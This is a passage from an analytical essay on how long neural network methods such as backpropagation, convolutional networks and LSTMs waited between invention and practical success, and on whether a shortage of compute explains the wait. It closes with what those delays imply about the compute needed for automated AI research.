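| Convolutional networks, first appearance | 1989 | 7 (7 to 8) | 23 (23 to 24) | – | – |
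| Convolutional networks, working demonstration | 1989 | 7 (7 to 8) | 23 (23 to 24) | – | – |
| Convolutional networks, usable recipe | 1998 | −2 (−2 to 7) | 14 (14 to 23) | – | – |
| Gated recurrence, first appearance | 1999 | – | – | 16 (15 to 16) | 17 (16 to 17) |
| Gated recurrence, working demonstration | 1999 | – | – | 16 (15 to 16) | 17 (16 to 17) |
| Gated recurrence, usable recipe | 2005 | – | – | 10 (3 to 15) | 11 (4 to 16) |

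On the best dates, the lag is 10 to 42 years for backpropagation, −2 to 23 years for convolutional networks and 10 to 17 years for gated recurrence. Looser definitions lengthen the longest lags. If convolutional networks don't need backpropagation, they date from 1979, and the lag to ImageNet is 33 years. If gated recurrence doesn't need a forget gate, it dates from 1991, and the lag to voice search is 24 years. A stricter definition that requires a recipe for deep networks or for photographs puts the start between 2010 and 2012, which cuts the lag to ImageNet to two years or less.

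The lag is negative because the people who built the cheque reader had invented the network, so they didn't have to wait for a recipe. Measuring the lag from the recipe makes most sense when the later success is an outsider's.

For backpropagation, the lag depends more on the choice of end date than on the choice of start date. With the end date fixed at 2012, changing the start date changes the lag by 12 years. With the start date fixed at 1986, moving the end date from cheque reading to machine translation changes the lag by 20 years. For convolutional networks, the corresponding figures are 9 and 16 years.

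Even the ranking of the three methods by lag depends on which events we compare. From first appearance to most famous success, the lag was longest for backpropagation (38 years), followed by convolutional networks (23) and gated recurrence (16, counting voice search as its success). From working demonstration to the first mass use listed in the table, the lag was longest for gated recurrence (16 years), followed by backpropagation (11) and convolutional networks (7).

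### Six algorithms and six datasets

In 2016 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross used lags to argue that a shortage of data, rather than of algorithms, may have held AI back. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay for the website Edge, he calculated how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six well-publicised advances.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
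|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Text from the web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 |
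| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over fifty Atari games | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross rounded these means to about 18 years and less than three years, and concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor. He suggested that the published algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until a good dataset shows how well they work, and that developing datasets could speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

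With only six cases, redating one or two of them changes the mean a lot. Wissner-Gross dated the convolutional network to 1989 and Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards, to 1992. But Fukushima had described his network in 1979, and Christopher Watkins had set out Q-learning in a doctoral thesis in 1989. If we use those earlier dates and leave the other four algorithms unchanged, the two lags are 35 and 26 years, and the mean for algorithms rises to 20.3. If we instead start from the methods closest to the programs that succeeded, AlexNet for photographs (2012) and DeepMind's first paper on Atari games (2013), both lags are two years and the mean falls to 10.8.

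He also dated the two columns by different rules. In five of the six cases he wrote that the program used a "variant" of the algorithm, but he counted from an early publication of the original, whereas for several datasets he counted from the version used. He listed Watson's documents as one year old because they were last updated the year before its 2011 win, although two of their sources, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, started in 2001 and 1971. He listed Google's text as zero years old because Google gathered it in the year of the breakthrough, though the company had been collecting web pages since the 1990s.

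One can remove this mismatch by dating both columns from the first appearance. The algorithms then have a mean lag of 20.3 years. If Watson's data date from the opening of Wikipedia and Google's from the company's founding in 1998, the datasets have a mean of 5.3. The ratio between the columns falls from almost seven to just under four, but the gap between them is still 15 years. (Dating Watson's data from Project Gutenberg would double the dataset mean to 10.3, though in 1971 the project consisted of a single typed document.)

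Dating both columns by the version used has a larger effect. The figure of 10.8 comes from applying that rule to only two of the algorithms. Programmers presumably also finished the winning versions of the other four shortly before the wins, so applying the rule to all six would lower the mean for algorithms to a year or two, about the same as for datasets. But that result is nearly automatic, because people rarely finish a winning program years before it wins.

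Under the fairer of the two consistent rules, the contrast keeps about half to two-thirds of its original strength when measured as a ratio, and almost all of it when measured in years. The pattern is real in these six cases, but it is weaker as evidence that data were the constraint, since people often assemble a dataset once they think a problem is within reach. The Atari collection, for example, was built to test programs that learn to play games, so its short lag is unsurprising. Wissner-Gross also left out a column for the age of the computers, which would probably show short lags too.

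Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025) takes the mismatch further. It lists four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers, training on human feedback, and reasoning models. It traces the ideas behind them to the 1990s or earlier, and the standard loss function for training such networks to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. AlexNet came more than sixty years after Shannon's work. But the essay dates each data source from its first use at scale, which is the breakthrough itself, so every data lag is zero by definition. ImageNet had been public for three years before AlexNet.

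The essay also shows that recent dates are easy to get wrong. It says training on human feedback was first proposed, "to my knowledge", in 2022, but Paul Christiano and colleagues had published a version for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017.

### Mensch's swarms of innovations

Economists had a longer dispute of the same kind. In a 1975 book, published in English as *Stalemate in Technology*, the German economist Gerhard Mensch claimed that basic innovations, those that establish new industries, come in swarms during depressions. He dated each innovation to the year a new material or technique first went into production or a new product first went on sale. *The Long Wave Debate 3*, Goldstein's review of the evidence on long economic cycles, lists Mensch's swarms, including one from 1871 to 1885 and another from 1926 to 1938.

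Mensch argued that firms neglect radical ideas while existing products are profitable, and take them up when falling profits leave no alternative. *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935* tied the stagnation of the 1920s to the surge of innovations in the 1930s in this way. The theory predicts more innovations during a depression and a shorter lag from invention to innovation.

In 1981 John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete objected that both patterns depended on how Mensch had chosen and dated his cases. He had taken 41 inventions from a list of 61 that John Jewkes and two colleagues had compiled for a different purpose. Silverberg notes that Jewkes and his colleagues never meant the list as a representative sample, and that it was more about inventions than innovations. Clark, Freeman and Soete redated the same cases after settling disagreements among themselves. Their dates differed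 substantially from Mensch's, and neither the shorter lags nor the swarms remained. They found some bunching in the 1930s, but mostly during the recovery.

Mensch dated the diesel locomotive to 1934, in the middle of the Depression. Another economist, Edwin Mansfield, preferred 1913, which takes it out of the Depression and shortens its lag by 21 years. Mansfield also questioned the selection, because Mensch counted the zip fastener as a basic innovation but left out the electronic computer and the contraceptive pill. With 41 cases, a few such decisions can create or remove a cluster.

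One remedy is to pool several people's lists, so that the quirks of each matter less. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, combined three lists into a sample of 311 cases, counting an innovation once for each list it appeared in. He found that the compilers often dated the same event differently, though usually by only a few years. Sometimes they had chosen different events. For the steamship, one compiler might take the first commercial success and another the first Atlantic crossing.

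Kleinknecht concluded that Clark, Freeman and Soete were right about Mensch's narrow swarms, but that innovations had still come in broad waves since the second half of the nineteenth century. By his account, the three critics later accepted that innovations might bunch in some periods, while still doubting that depressions caused the bunching. The pooled lists were less independent than they look, because the other two compilers knew Mensch's list when they made their own.

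Another difficulty is that chance alone produces clusters. Suppose that basic innovations occur independently at a steady average of four per decade. The number in any one decade then follows the Poisson distribution, and the probability of eight or more is about 5 per cent. We should therefore expect about one such decade by luck in the 22 that Mensch studied. A historian who picks out the busy decades and tests whether they are busier than the others will probably find that they are. Silverberg raises this objection to the way Kleinknecht and others divided history into periods.

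He and Bart Verspagen tried to avoid these problems in *Breaking the waves* by counting each innovation once, using the earliest available date, and fitting a statistical model for counts of rare events. They found more variation than the Poisson distribution allows, so innovations cluster somewhat, but not at regular intervals. After thirty years, economists still disagreed about whether there was a pattern to explain. *Cycles in basic innovations* (2005) fitted repeating waves to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years.

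Dating an old algorithm is no easier than dating the diesel locomotive, and Wissner-Gross had six cases, compared with Mensch's 41. Silverberg and Verspagen took the most useful precaution in the economic dispute by fixing a single dating rule and applying it to every case. This doesn't make the dates correct, but it stops the researcher from choosing the date that suits the theory in each case.

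### Methods that succeeded and methods still waiting

Piatier (1984), in *Long Waves and Industrial Revolutions*, reports that in the examples Freeman and Mensch studied, going from invention to innovation took between 10 and 50 years, and 25 on average. Most of the lags in the table above fall in the same range, so the history of neural networks may not be unusual. But both sets of figures include only inventions that eventually succeeded.

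Counting only methods that have already succeeded makes lags look shorter than they are. Suppose ten methods published in the same year will succeed after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years, for an average of 27.5. After 25 years, a historian can see only the first five successes, whose average lag is 15 years. The bias is worse for younger methods. One published ten years ago can appear in the sample only if its lag was ten years or less, so research will seem to be speeding up even if lags haven't changed.

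Fame has the opposite effect, favoring methods with long lags. People tell the story of backpropagation partly because it took so long to succeed, whereas there is little to tell about a method that succeeds at once. The residual network won the 2015 ImageNet contest in the month its inventors described it, so its lag is zero. The average lag in a collection of famous neglected methods, including the three here, therefore doesn't show how long a typical method takes to succeed.

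Methods that have not yet succeeded at large scale should stay in the sample, with the time elapsed so far as their minimum lag. Fukushima's learning rule for the neocognitron dates from 1979 and has no known large-scale success, so its lag as of 2026 is at least 47 years. Capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues presented in 2017 as an improvement on convolutional networks, have a lag of at least nine years.

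Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their solution works here too. Take five methods, three of which succeeded after 10, 20 and 30 years, while the other two are still waiting after 25 and 40. The share still waiting after t years is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ),

where the product runs over every lag up to t at which a method succeeded, dᵢ is the number that succeeded at that lag, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before. After 10 years the share is 4/5. After 20 it is 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. The method that is only 25 years old then leaves the calculation, since nobody knows what will happen to it later. After 30 years one of the two remaining methods succeeds, and the share falls to 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10. Half the methods have therefore succeeded only by year 30, whereas the median of the three finished lags is 20.

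The calculation assumes that methods that have not yet succeeded have the same prospects as those that succeeded at a similar age, which overestimates the prospects of methods that don't work. It also needs a list that somebody drew up without knowing which methods would succeed. One could take every learning method in the proceedings of the 1989 conference where LeCun's group presented its second postal network and follow each to the present. This would be tedious but feasible, and it would give a much better idea of how unusual the famous lags are.

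### How to report a lag

A lag should name both events so that readers can check it, as in "23 years from the postal digits of 1989 to the ImageNet win of 2012". It should also have a range, which here is 23 to 24 years because Zhang's network of 1988 may meet the full definition. If a different definition would change the lag by more than that, the entry should give the alternative separately, here 33 years from the neocognitron, so that readers don't mistake a disagreement about definitions for uncertainty about the documents. An unfinished lag takes the form "at least 47 years, no payoff found by 2026".

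Any comparison or average of lags should use the same kind of start date throughout. The date an idea first appeared suits a study of how long the field overlooked it. The date of the usable recipe is better for studying what prevented people from using a method, because before then they lacked instructions, whatever else they may have lacked.

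## Testing whether a shortage of compute explains the lag

If a lack of compute was the only thing that kept neural networks from classifying photographs, they would have succeeded as soon as somebody could afford the training run, however old the method was. The compute explanation therefore predicts the year of success, not the length of the lag. Redating backpropagation from 1986 to 1970 adds 16 years to the lag but doesn't change what computers cost in any year, so it can neither confirm nor refute this explanation.

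A payoff usually needs several things, and it can't come before the last of them:

payoff year ≥ max(M, C, D, S, W),

where M is the year the method was complete, C the year the compute became affordable, D the year the data existed, S the year the software did, and W the year people were willing to try. The invention date enters only as M. If M is earlier than C, a complete method was waiting for computers, and compute can explain the years between the two. If M is later, the computers were waiting for the method. Any years between C and the payoff need another explanation. For example, if a method was complete in 1998, its training run became affordable in 2005 and it succeeded in 2012, compute explains at most seven of the fourteen years.

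### The case for compute

Hooker compares deep networks to the programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, when they had electronic components. On her account, researchers knew by the early 1980s that neural networks needed machines that do many calculations in parallel. Several groups built such machines in the following years, but they could not keep paying for new chips without a consumer market. Graphics cards solved this problem by accident, because video gamers were already buying them.

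Others who know the hardware well agree. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) repeats Hooker's argument and treats AlexNet as the tipping point. LeCun (2019) titled one slide "The History of Neural Nets is Inextricable from Hardware" in *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk at a chip designers' conference.

The fall in the price of computing was large enough to matter. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) put the growth in raw computing power per euro at 100 to 1,000 times per decade. Over the 23 years from the 1989 work on postal digits to AlexNet in 2012, that compounds to between 40,000 and 8 million times. In a 2021 piece titled *2011*, co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber went further, claiming that the only really important task for convolutional networks at that time was "to greatly accelerate known techniques" with graphics cards. His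 laboratory did much of this acceleration, so he has an interest in presenting it as important.

Marvin Minsky, whom Paul Werbos had once asked to sponsor his work on backpropagation, said in an interview published in 1991 that the method typically took 100,000 repetitions and that "in 1970 the computers were perhaps too slow and expensive to do it". When the interviewer asked whether computational cost was the reason he had thought it impractical, Minsky agreed, but said he had also expected the method to get stuck in a local minimum. A faster computer would have helped answer that second objection only by letting somebody test it.

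The best evidence comes from people who had the method but ran short of computer time. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) wrote in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* that the "huge computational resources required" had hindered work on large tasks. Witbrock had been training recurrent networks at Carnegie Mellon University to recognise spoken digits. A typical run made about 10,000 passes through the data and took a week on a Convex C-1, a small supercomputer. Witbrock and Zagha thought that a simulator several orders of magnitude faster might allow a serious attempt at transcribing general English. They had a reason to stress the need for a faster simulator, since they were presenting one. Still, the week-long runs are good evidence that compute limited at least one group.

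Hooker also cites the Anna Karenina principle, that a project fails if it lacks any one of several things. This agrees with the formula above, but it weakens her conclusion. If it is right, deep networks needed more than good hardware to work, even though bad hardware alone was enough to stop them.

### What the training runs would have cost in 1989

A connection takes one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, half of it for the error signals and half for the slopes. The training compute is therefore roughly

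6 × connections × examples × passes.

The postal network of 1989 had 64,660 connections and made 23 passes through 7,291 digits, which gives 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations.

The layer sizes that Krizhevsky and his co-authors published for AlexNet imply about 665 million connections in the five convolutional layers and 59 million in the three fully connected ones. The network made about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, so training took 6 × 724 million × 1.2 million × 90, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two graphics cards could in theory have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in five and a half days, so the estimate implies that they ran at a little under a third of their maximum speed, which is plausible.

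AlexNet therefore took about seven million times as much computation as the postal network. The table converts this into time on 1989 machines. Speeds are in connections trained per second, counting the forward and backward passes together.

| Machine | Speed | Postal network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation | 42,000 | 3 days | 59,000 years |
| SPARCstation 1 workstation | 112,000 | 27 hours | 22,000 years |
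| Connection Machine CM-2 | 40 million | 4.5 minutes | 62 years |
| Cray Y-MP, at its theoretical peak | 444 million | 24 seconds | 5.6 years |
| IBM GF11 | 900 million | 12 seconds | 2.8 years |
| Two graphics cards of 2012 | 165 billion | – | 5.5 days |

The workstation speeds come from the postal experiments. Le Cun and colleagues trained their second network, with 98,442 connections, on a SPARCstation in about three days. The figure for the CM-2, which had 65,536 simple processors, comes from *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues. (Xiru Zhang worked for the machine's manufacturer and is not the Wei Zhang of the 1988 convolutional network.) Witbrock and Zagha measured the speed of the GF11, an experimental machine at an IBM laboratory, with 356 of its 566 processors working. The Cray sold for about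 $20 million.

The supercomputers would have taken much longer to train AlexNet than these times suggest. The GF11 reached its speed by giving every processor a complete copy of the network and a different set of examples. A copy of AlexNet wouldn't have fit, because it has 60 million weights and each processor could store only about half a million numbers in its main memory. The processors also had to add up their weight changes before applying them, so the network learned less from each pass. The program NETtalk could learn in 10 passes with a correction after every example, but Witbrock and Zagha doubted that 10 pooled corrections could achieve the same. AlexNet's training images would also have filled about 236 gigabytes uncompressed, while the whole GF11 had 1.14 gigabytes of memory.

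So nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1989, but people with access to the best machines could have trained networks much larger than the postal one. The GF11 could have done about 50,000 times as much computation in one week as the postal network's training required. Hooker lists the Connection Machine among parallel computers that suited logic programming and not neural networks. That may be true of the original 1985 model, but the CM-2 ran backpropagation about a thousand times as fast as the Sun-4 workstation. Fast parallel hardware for neural networks existed by 1989, but it was scarce and expensive, and its owners had other uses for it.

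The same arithmetic applies to Minsky's remark. The 1986 symmetry experiment used 17 weights, including the units' thresholds, and made 1,425 sweeps through 64 patterns, which took about 9 million operations. The IBM 7094, the early-1960s computer that Seppo Linnainmaa used in Copenhagen, did roughly 100,000 such operations a second, so it could have run the experiment in about a minute and a half. It would have taken less than two hours to run a network with 1,000 connections through Minsky's 100,000 repetitions. The postal network would have taken over a week, and longer if the machine had to read the images from tape.

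Minsky was therefore right that practical problems were too expensive in 1970, when a week on a large computer was far beyond most research budgets. But small demonstrations were affordable, so a shortage of compute can't explain why nobody published one between Werbos's 1974 thesis and the 1985 report, unless people needed many more trial runs than the published experiments suggest.

One can also estimate when AlexNet's training run became affordable. Its two graphics cards cost about $1,000 together, so a laboratory with $100,000 could have bought the same computing power when it cost 100 times as much. That was in 2005 if prices fell a thousandfold per decade, 2002 if they fell a hundredfold, and 1999 if computing power per dollar doubled every two years. These dates assume that the laboratory could have divided the work among many computers, and Cireşan and colleagues warned that the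 delay in sending messages between computers makes this hard. The later end of the range is therefore more plausible. C still depends on the laboratory's budget, but for a rich laboratory it was probably some years before 2012.

### An old recipe on a graphics card

If a shortage of compute was the only obstacle, old training methods should work on new hardware without other changes. Cireşan and colleagues came close to testing this in 2010 on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. They trained fully connected networks with plain backpropagation, without weight sharing, momentum or layer-by-layer pretraining.

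Compute was necessary for their best result, a network with five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights that misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. It trained for 114.5 hours on a graphics card that ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. On the processor, the run would have taken about six months. By their estimate, processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the late 1990s, so the run would have taken ten years then.

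The same kinds of network needed much less computing to reach a slightly worse result. They got below 1 per cent error in under two hours on the graphics card. The same training would have taken up to three days on an ordinary processor of 2010, and about two months on one from the late 1990s. A patient researcher could have tried this in 1998, when the much smaller LeNet-5 also had an error rate of about 1 per cent.

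The training images are the main difficulty in interpreting the experiment. Before every pass, the program rotated or slanted, rescaled and warped all 60,000 of them, with the warping meant to imitate involuntary movements of hand muscles. The network hardly ever saw the same image twice, and Cireşan and colleagues said this was why it could have so many weights and still do well on new digits. They listed the distorted images among the things they needed and reported no run without them, so we don't know how well a graphics card and plain backpropagation would have done with the original images.

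The technique for warping images dated from 2003, when a convolutional network used it to reach an error rate of 0.40 per cent. The plain network trained on a graphics card misread only five fewer digits in 10,000, which could easily be luck. Its improvement over the best earlier plain network without a preparation stage, which had one hidden layer and misread 0.70 per cent, is too large to be luck. On this problem, the graphics card let a plain network catch up with a better-designed one.

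More computation did not reliably help either. A network with nine hidden layers trained for 107.7 hours and misread 44 digits, while one with four hidden layers trained for 66.7 hours and misread 41. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported that combining several networks did a little better, misreading 0.31 per cent of digits.

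The recipe was not entirely old, either. The activation curve and its constants came from the LeNet-5 article of 1998, and the step size shrank from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ during training. The experiment shows what the methods of 1998 and 2003 could do with the hardware of 2010. It is weaker evidence of what a reader could have done with only the *Nature* paper of 1986 and a very fast computer.

### New know-how on the 1989 problem

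Andrej Karpathy tried the reverse in 2022, when he reran the postal network of 1989 and then improved it with later techniques. The original digits appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 × 16 pixels and sampled sets of the same size as the originals. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 article leaves out or that he found unclear. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original, so 82 is the baseline for his later versions.

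The last column estimates how long each version would have taken on the original workstation, assuming the time grows with the number of digits processed.

| Version | Training digits | Passes | Test errors | Time in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 82 | 3 days |
| With a modern loss function | 7,291 | 23 | 87 | 3 days |
| Also with a modern rule for the step sizes | 7,291 | 23 | 72 | 3 days |
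| Also with images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 43 | 8 days |
| Also with dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 80 | 32 | 10 days |
| Copy of the 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 | 3 months |
| All the changes, more data | 50,000 | Not stated | 24 | – |

(Dropout switches off some units at random during training, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them.)

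Faster hardware alone did not reduce the errors. Karpathy's laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times as fast as the workstation, with much the same result. He also checked that extra passes with the original method made little difference. Later techniques removed 50 of the 82 errors using about three and a half times the computation, while more data removed 28 using about 30 times the computation.

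On this problem, then, LeCun's group lacked know-how more than computing power. Someone in 1989 who knew the techniques of 2022 could have cut the error rate by 60 per cent in less than two weeks on a workstation. But other researchers took 33 years to find those techniques, in part by running experiments on much faster computers. Karpathy also judged each change by the errors on the test digits, which makes the final figures look a little better than they would on fresh digits.

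He thought he had used up the easy improvements, and that going much further would have required a larger network and therefore a bigger computer. So his experiment shows that compute was not the first limit on recognising small grey digits, but it can't show the same for colour photographs.

### Causes that arrived together

The remaining difficulty is that several other obstacles disappeared at about the same time as the high price of computing.

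**Labelled data.** AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and no public collection of that size existed when LeNet-5 appeared in 1998.

**Programming tools.** According to Cireşan and colleagues, anyone training a network on a graphics card before 2007 had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C. Schmidhuber lists speed-ups of 20 times for an ordinary network in 2004, 4 times for a shallow convolutional network in 2006, and 60 times for a deep one in 2011. The cards also improved in those years, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tools.

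Hooker also writes that neural networks were cumbersome to program in LISP, one of the two main languages of AI research, and that better tools such as Lush spread only in the 2000s. But Geoffrey Hinton wrote his first backpropagation program in LISP in a weekend, and Lush was a later name for the simulator that LeCun's group already used in 1989. Software was probably more of an obstacle for outsiders than for the people whose results became famous.

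Around 2010, researchers settled on better rules for choosing activation curves and starting weights. This cause overlaps with compute, because a network that learns faster needs fewer operations. Krizhevsky and his co-authors reported that in one test a small network with rectified units learned six times as fast as one with the older curve. If computer speed doubles every two years, hardware takes about five years to provide the same gain.

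Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published an attempt to train very large plain networks on MNIST. Their reasons included that deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones, and that training might take weeks or months on an ordinary computer. Lack of interest is hard to separate from lack of compute here, since slow computers discourage researchers from trying, and discouraged researchers don't ask for time on fast ones.

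The growth of training compute gives some evidence about researchers' interest, because it suggests that many of them used less compute before 2010 than they could have. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that the training compute of well-known systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, and about every six months afterward. Moore's law alone can account for the first rate but not the second. The earlier trend ended at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in 2010, and AlexNet used over 2,000 times as much two years later. Two more years on the old trend would account for a factor of about 2, and the move to graphics cards for another 40 to 60. Researchers could presumably have obtained the remaining factor of about 20 or 30 earlier by training for longer or buying more machines. This estimate is rough, since the earlier trend is based on only 19 systems,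 chosen because they were famous.

Cases in which one cause was present without the others are more informative than dates. Schmidhuber's group won the 2011 traffic-sign contest with DanNet, which ran on graphics cards but did not use ImageNet, rectified units or dropout, so none of those three was necessary for a convolutional network to win a vision contest. Fast training was very likely important here, although the group also combined several networks.

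In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the runner-up had the same photographs as AlexNet but no large neural network, and it made far more errors, so labelled data were not enough for the rival methods of the time. Nobody can examine a large convolutional network trained on a million labelled photographs with the slow computers of 2000, or one trained on a small set of photographs with the fast computers of 2012 and every other technique the same. Without such cases, how much compute and data each contributed to AlexNet's success remains unknown.

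### Applying the tests to the three methods

Compute was necessary for a method's practical success if the method could not have succeeded when it did on the machines of an earlier decade. It was sufficient if faster machines alone would have brought that success sooner, given the same data and know-how.

Whether a shortage of compute explains the lag in backpropagation depends on which results are meant. A computer from the early 1960s could have run at least the symmetry experiment, so the small demonstrations of 1985 and 1986 did not require faster machines. Threshold units with no usable slope, sceptical supervisors and unread reports explain that delay better. The large networks of 2010 to 2012 did need far more compute than earlier machines could provide. But there is no good evidence that compute alone was enough, since the successful runs also used distorted images, better starting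 weights or a large new dataset.

The case that a shortage of compute explains the lag is strongest for convolutional networks. The method was complete in 1989 and a usable recipe existed by 1998, but nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1989. A shortage of compute can therefore explain the wait from 1989 until the early 2000s, at least for classifying photographs. It explains much less of the wait after that. A rich laboratory could probably have afforded the training run by about 2005, but ImageNet did not exist until 2009. For a graduate student with $1,000, compute remained a constraint until shortly before 2012. Reading cheques took so little compute that banks were using convolutional networks for it in 1996, long before graphics cards were useful for training.

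Compute might have been sufficient in one narrow case, the traffic-sign contest. The contest supplied its own labelled images, and DanNet's main ingredients, apart from its speed, were public by 2003. With the computers of 2011, a good laboratory could perhaps have produced a similar result several years earlier, but someone would still have had to collect the images and think a neural network was worth trying.

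The evidence is weakest for gated recurrence. The version with a forget gate dates from 1999, so a shortage of compute can explain the years before that only if it slowed the research itself. Witbrock's week-long runs suggest that recurrent networks for speech were slow to train in 1989, but those networks had no gates. Google's engineers reported that training one of their translation models in 2016 took about six days on 96 graphics cards. That is roughly 50 times as many card-days as AlexNet needed, on newer cards, so plentiful compute was clearly necessary for the translation product.

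But that product also depended on know-how that did not exist in 1999 or 2005. Google's translation system used a design from 2014, in which one network reads a sentence and another writes its translation. Its voice search used a training technique from 2006 that lets a network learn from recordings without anyone marking when each sound occurs. Both also needed very large collections of text or speech, which few organisations outside the big technology companies had. Nobody seems to have rerun the LSTM of 2000 on modern hardware with the data of its day, or trained a modern version with only the compute available in 2000. Karpathy ran his experiment alone, on a laptop, in his spare time. A similar experiment for speech would show whether a shortage of compute explains most of the delay between 2005 and 2015.

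## What the dates imply about the compute that research needs

Companies that build large AI systems now use them to help develop the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI systems could do all of this work as well as experts, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, but those researchers would still have to share the same computers for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this constraint as one of the strongest objections to the idea that progress would then accelerate without new hardware.

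People who disagree about how much compute research needs can both cite the long lags between the invention of neural network methods and their practical use. Some conclude that ideas are useless without compute. Others note that people with hardly any compute had the ideas anyway, and infer that a great deal of thinking that takes little compute should produce many more.

### Discovering, recognising and exploiting

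The claim that old ideas needed a lot of training compute before they worked well is different from the claim that finding them took a lot of experimental compute. The early dates support the first claim and count against the second. Linnainmaa worked out the reverse mode in a park, and Hochreiter designed his gates on paper, decades before anyone had the compute to train the networks that made such methods famous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also distinguishes training compute from experimental compute, but leaves both bottlenecks out of its economic model.

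The late arrival of a usable recipe can be evidence that research needs a lot of experiment compute, but only if people found the recipe through many compute-intensive trials. Some of the know-how in these histories came from calculation, such as the rule for starting weights in "Efficient BackProp", which follows from a few lines of algebra. Other parts needed trial and error, so the length of each training run limited how fast people could learn. A group whose network takes three days to train, like the postal network of 1989, can try about 120 versions a year on one workstation, or 52 if each run takes a week.

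A new method has to be discovered, recognised and exploited, and each step has its own need for compute. Discovering a method means stating it, recognising it means getting enough evidence that it beats the alternatives to justify building on it, and exploiting it means carrying out the training run that produces the practical benefit. Rumelhart's group discovered backpropagation in 1982 but recognised its value only around 1985, even though the experiments that convinced them used a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train AlexNet.

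### The cost of 36 recent innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop more recent ideas. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, a language model from Meta, or DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper, and recorded the total speed of the hardware where he could. The models in the 2017 transformer paper took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, about 85 times as many as AlexNet's training run, on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

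Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are more efficient ways to do the same calculation, so a few training steps are enough to check them, though one needed about 1,500 GPUs at once. Among the other 27, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), which Barnett's abstract describes as doubling each year. Computing speed per dollar improved by only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

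Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. Either a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a limit of eight H100s, graphics processors common in AI data centres, would still have allowed about half of them. In his table, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ operations each, under a hundredth of what any of the seven most compute-intensive took. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

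The result for the hardware limit is less certain than the one for operations. Barnett gives a hardware speed for only 23 of the innovations, and 12 of the 13 without one are in the half that used the most operations. Papers also mostly describe the runs that worked, which is a larger problem and affects both results. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, since they leave out failed and exploratory runs. He adds that they are not a lower bound on what researchers needed, because people with less compute would have used it more carefully.

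### Changing the origin of an entry

Barnett dates each innovation to the paper that introduced or validated it. These can be different papers, and for some entries he uses a late one. For example, his entry for mixture of experts is DeepSeekMoE, from January 2024, at 1.19 × 10²³ operations. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trace the design's foundations to a 1991 paper and its use in language models to 2017.

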